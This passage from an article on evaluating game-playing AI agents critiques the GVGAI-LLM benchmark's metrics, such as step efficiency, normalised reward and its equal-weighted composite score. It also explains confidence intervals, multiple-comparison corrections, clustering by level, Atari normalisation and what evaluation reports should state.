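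*Flower* has the opposite problem, because picking a flower early changes the grid and so counts as a meaningful step, even though it forfeits points. Each flower becomes worth up to ten points if left to grow. In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) trained RL agents on this game and found that their scores fell as they got faster at moving from flower to flower, because they picked the flowers too early. The RL agents averaged 229 points, while a planning agent that used A* search averaged 605.

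The rule about cancelling moves is also unclear. The shortest route through the key maze begins with two moves up, two right and two down. The second move up and the first move down fall within the same four steps, but both are needed to get around a wall. Software that compares only directions would wrongly exclude them. An agent that walks the full length of the nine-cell dead end and back wastes 18 steps, but the four-step rule would exclude only the few around the turn.

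Reversing a move isn't a reliable sign of bad play. Language models immediately reversed their previous move in 18 per cent of steps in episodes they won, compared with 15 per cent in episodes they lost. Li and colleagues suggest that the winning models were revising failed plans, though the difference may also come from the mix of games. Either way, it gives no reason to penalise reversals.

### Step efficiency

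Step efficiency compares the length of an agent's wins with the longest run that anyone recorded on the level:

step efficiency = 1 − (average steps in won runs / most steps in any run)

An agent that always solves the key maze in the minimum of fifteen moves has an efficiency of 1 − 15/15, or zero, if there are no other runs. If another agent then wanders until the limit of 6,000 steps, the first agent's efficiency rises to 1 − 15/6,000, or 0.9975, even though its play hasn't changed.

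The efficiency formula gives no value for an agent that never wins, but Li and colleagues report values for such cases. In their test of GPT-4o-mini on 118 games, they list an efficiency of 0.975 for *Invest*, which the model never won, and zero for *Surround*, which it always won. The software may have averaged the length of all runs instead of only the won ones, which would make a quick loss count as efficient. Almost every game from *Lemmings* to the end of the alphabetical list has a value of exactly zero, so some of these zeros may be missing data.

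### Normalised reward

Games award points on very different scales, so Li and colleagues convert each reward r to a number between 0 and 1:

R = (r − lowest reward) / (highest reward − lowest reward + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The lowest and highest rewards come from the experiment, so each agent's score depends on which other agents took part. The table uses three invented rewards to show how the scores change when a fourth agent joins.

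| Agent | Reward | Three agents only | Fourth agent earns 110 | Fourth agent earns −70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B | 20 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| C | 30 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

An agent can score 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 for the same play, depending on the rewards the other agents earn. If all agents earn the same reward, they all score zero, even if that reward is the maximum possible.

Li and colleagues' wording could also mean that they scale each agent's rewards only against its own runs. Other agents would then not affect an agent's score, but the scores would not be comparable between agents. An agent that earned between 0 and 1 point could have the same average scaled reward as one that earned between 0 and 100.

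Fixed reference points solve both problems. A benchmark could set 0 at the average reward of random play and 1 at the best possible reward, and keep those values when new agents are added.

### The overall score

The overall score is the plain average of the meaningful step ratio, the number of steps (inverted so that shorter runs score higher), the normalised reward and the win rate. The win rate therefore makes up only a quarter of the score. In this invented example, an agent that always loses scores higher than one that always wins.

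| | Meaningful steps | Steps, inverted | Reward | Win rate | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dies quickly | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Wins slowly | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.600 |

Something similar happens in the real data, but across games rather than agents. GPT-4o-mini scored higher in *Brainman*, which it never won (0.450), than in *Surround*, which it always won (0.349).

A shift in the reward scale can also change how the average ranks agents. Suppose agents B and C from the earlier table have the same win rate and number of steps, but B's meaningful step ratio is 0.3 higher. With three agents, C leads overall by 0.05. Adding the fourth agent, which earns 110, puts B ahead of C by 0.05.

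Li and colleagues justify the equal weights by showing that the components are not strongly correlated. But their correlation analysis includes the distance travelled instead of the reward, so it doesn't test the actual score. Low correlation is also a poor argument for equal weights, since the result of a coin toss would be uncorrelated with the other components and still should be given no weight.

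GVGAI-LLM's separate formula for a game's difficulty is better because it gives win rate a weight of 0.6 and reward and step efficiency 0.2 each. An agent that always wins therefore scores at least 0.6, and one that never wins scores at most 0.4. RHAE, the ARC-AGI-3 score, goes further by giving no credit for efficiency on levels the agent didn't complete. For GVGAI-LLM, the simplest solution is to rank agents by win rate and report the other measures separately.

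### What 25 runs can show

Each language model lost all 25 of its *Boulderdash* episodes, but its true win rate may not be zero. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and calculated a 95 per cent interval each time, about 95 per cent of those intervals should contain the true value.

The usual textbook formula for a win rate p over n runs is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With no wins it gives an interval from 0 to 0, which wrongly suggests certainty. Li and colleagues use the Wilson interval instead, where z is 1.96:

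[ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

If an agent wins 0 of 25 runs, the interval for its true win rate is 0 to 13 per cent. The upper limit makes sense because an agent with a true win rate of 13 per cent would lose all 25 runs about 3 per cent of the time.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulated results to test methods for computing confidence intervals. Even with 100 questions, the textbook formula's 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time. Wilson intervals worked well on small samples.

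Li and colleagues use Fisher's exact test to compare two agents. Suppose one agent wins all five runs on a level and another loses all five. If the agents were equally good, all 252 ways of distributing the five wins among the ten runs would be equally likely. Only two of these give one agent all the wins, so the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme by chance, is 2/252, or about 0.008.

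Li and colleagues made 697 comparisons between models, so a p-value of 0.008 is less convincing than it would be for a single comparison. Even if all the models were equally good, some comparisons would probably show large differences by chance. The strictest common correction, Bonferroni, multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons and caps the result at 1. Here the product is greater than 1, so the corrected p-value is 1.

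Li and colleagues used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the differences called significant. Under this method, a p-value of 0.008 would pass if at least 111 of the 697 comparisons had p-values that low. They say the corrected value exceeds 1, but that is the Bonferroni result. No comparison passed under either method.

The models may still have differed in ability, because five runs per level are too few for so many tests. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian estimates, which give the probability that one agent is better. If every win rate is equally likely beforehand, an agent that wins all five runs on a level has a 99.9 per cent probability of being better there than one that wins none. But that figure doesn't correct for picking the most striking of many comparisons.

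The right correction for multiple comparisons depends on what the researchers set out to compare. In *Escape*, Gemini 3 Flash won 24 of 25 episodes and OLETS won 17, which gives a p-value of about 0.02 if the runs are independent. Their Wilson intervals overlap slightly (80 to 99 per cent and 48 to 83 per cent), but overlapping intervals don't rule out a significant difference. If the researchers had chosen this comparison alone in advance, it would need no correction. If they compared the two agents in all six games, the Bonferroni correction would raise the p-value to 0.14, while the difference would narrowly remain significant under Benjamini–Hochberg.

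### Five levels are not 25 trials

Llama-3.2-90b won no games of *Aliens* without a history of past moves, and 13 of 25 with one. If all the runs are independent, this improvement is very unlikely to be luck.

The episodes are not fully independent because the model played each level five times, and an agent that does well on a level once tends to do well on it again. For instance, Llama-3.1-405b won two *Aliens* episodes without history, both on the same level.

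In an extreme case, an agent might win every run on three levels and none on the other two. Its win rate is 60 per cent, and the usual formula gives a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of about 10 percentage points. But more runs on these levels would add no information, so the agent has in effect produced only five results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for similar results within a group (here, the runs on each level). The clustered standard error for this agent is 22 points.

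The same problem occurs in real tests. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. But Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors are also unreliable with very few groups, so they would be unreliable with only five levels.

Whether the 25 *Aliens* runs can be pooled depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. In *Aliens*, the five levels are the fixed questions. Pooling the runs is reasonable for a claim about those levels, and there is strong evidence that history helped Llama-3.2-90b on them.

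A claim about *Aliens* levels in general needs a test that treats each level as one result. If history made no difference, the win rate on each level would be equally likely to rise or fall. With five levels, there are 32 possible patterns of rises and falls, and in only two of them do all the levels change in the same direction. The p-value therefore can't be lower than 2/32, or about 0.06, however large the improvement. With six levels, it could be as low as about 0.03.

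Playing more levels is usually better than repeating the same ones. Miller works through an example in which an item's chance of success is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. Applied to game levels, his formula gives these standard errors for the win rate.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 levels, 5 runs each | 25 | 15 |
| 5 levels, unlimited runs | Unlimited | 13 |
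| 25 levels, 1 run each | 25 | 10 |

Under this assumption, one run on each of 25 levels gives a more precise estimate than any number of runs on five levels. All agents should play the same levels, so that researchers can compare them level by level and differences in difficulty largely cancel out.

### Combining games

An overall score for several games depends on how researchers combine the individual scores. Gemini 3 Flash and OLETS have the same average win rate across GVGAI-LLM's six games, but they differ on other summary statistics.

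| Summary of the six win rates | Gemini 3 Flash | OLETS |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 54 | 54 |
| Median | 72 | 62 |
| Geometric mean, with zero counted as 1 | 23 | 30 |

The median ignores how badly an agent does in its worst games, which helps Gemini 3 Flash. The geometric mean heavily penalises scores near zero, and Gemini has two such scores while OLETS has one. Researchers should therefore choose the summary statistic before they see the results.

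Win rates at least share a scale. Points do not, so Atari researchers usually convert them to human-normalised scores:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

A normalised score is 0 for random play and 1 for the human reference. In *Boxing*, random play gets 0.1 points and the human reference is 12.1, so an agent with 60.1 points has a normalised score of 5. In *Private Eye*, the two values are 24.9 and 69,571.3, so an agent with 7,000 points has a normalised score of 0.1. These reference values are fixed, so new agents don't change old scores. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses the values from DeepMind's 2015 work.

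An agent can score above 1 and still play worse than the best people. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) reports a median normalised score of 44, or 4,400 per cent, for human world records. Ying and colleagues divide by the median human score without subtracting the random score, so in some of their games an agent can get credit for points that random play would also earn.

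*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends combining normalised scores with the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores pooled from all runs and games. For the invented scores 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 12, the mean is 1.78, which looks superhuman because of a single game, while the interquartile mean is 0.33.

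The interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, doesn't suit individual wins and losses. An agent that won fewer than a quarter of its runs would score zero, and one that won more than three quarters would score 100 per cent. It also leaves out complete failures in a few games, so readers still need the results for each game.

Agarwal and colleagues show uncertainty with a stratified bootstrap. For each game, a program draws as many runs as there were originally, at random and with repeats allowed, and then recalculates the interquartile mean. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. The intervals were accurate with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. The bootstrap also shows no uncertainty for a game that an agent always lost, since every new sample contains only losses.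 When runs share a level or a match, the program should draw whole levels or matches instead of single runs, as Zhang and colleagues did for their board games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.2 points higher in one harness than in another, but the interval for that difference ran from −8.6 to 9.3, so the result doesn't show which harness gives higher scores.

For RL agents, a run in this method means a whole training run followed by a test, because two networks trained the same way can play very differently. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, and their results suggest that at least one published ranking was the wrong way round. Li and colleagues describe repeated test episodes for PPO and DQN but no repeated training, so their scores may show how well one trained network plays rather than how well the algorithm works. Bontrager and colleagues trained five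 agents per game, which is a better basis for judging an algorithm.

### What a report should state

To compare language-model, tree-search and RL agents, a reader needs the following information:

- **Claim:** whether the results concern these particular levels, new levels of the same games, or new games.
- **Agents:** the exact model or program version, the test date, and the full harness, search settings or training procedure.
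- **Information:** which agents received the rules, strategy tips or a simulator.
- **Practice:** the number of steps each agent played before the test, and on which levels.
- **Budget:** the time, tokens, simulator calls and money used, including training costs.
- **Runs:** wins and attempts for every level, the number of separate training runs, and how the researchers scored invalid replies and timeouts.
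- **Scoring:** the main measure, chosen before the test, with its formula, fixed reference values and the score of random play.
- **Uncertainty:** an interval for each main difference, whether it treats runs or levels as independent, and how many comparisons the researchers made.
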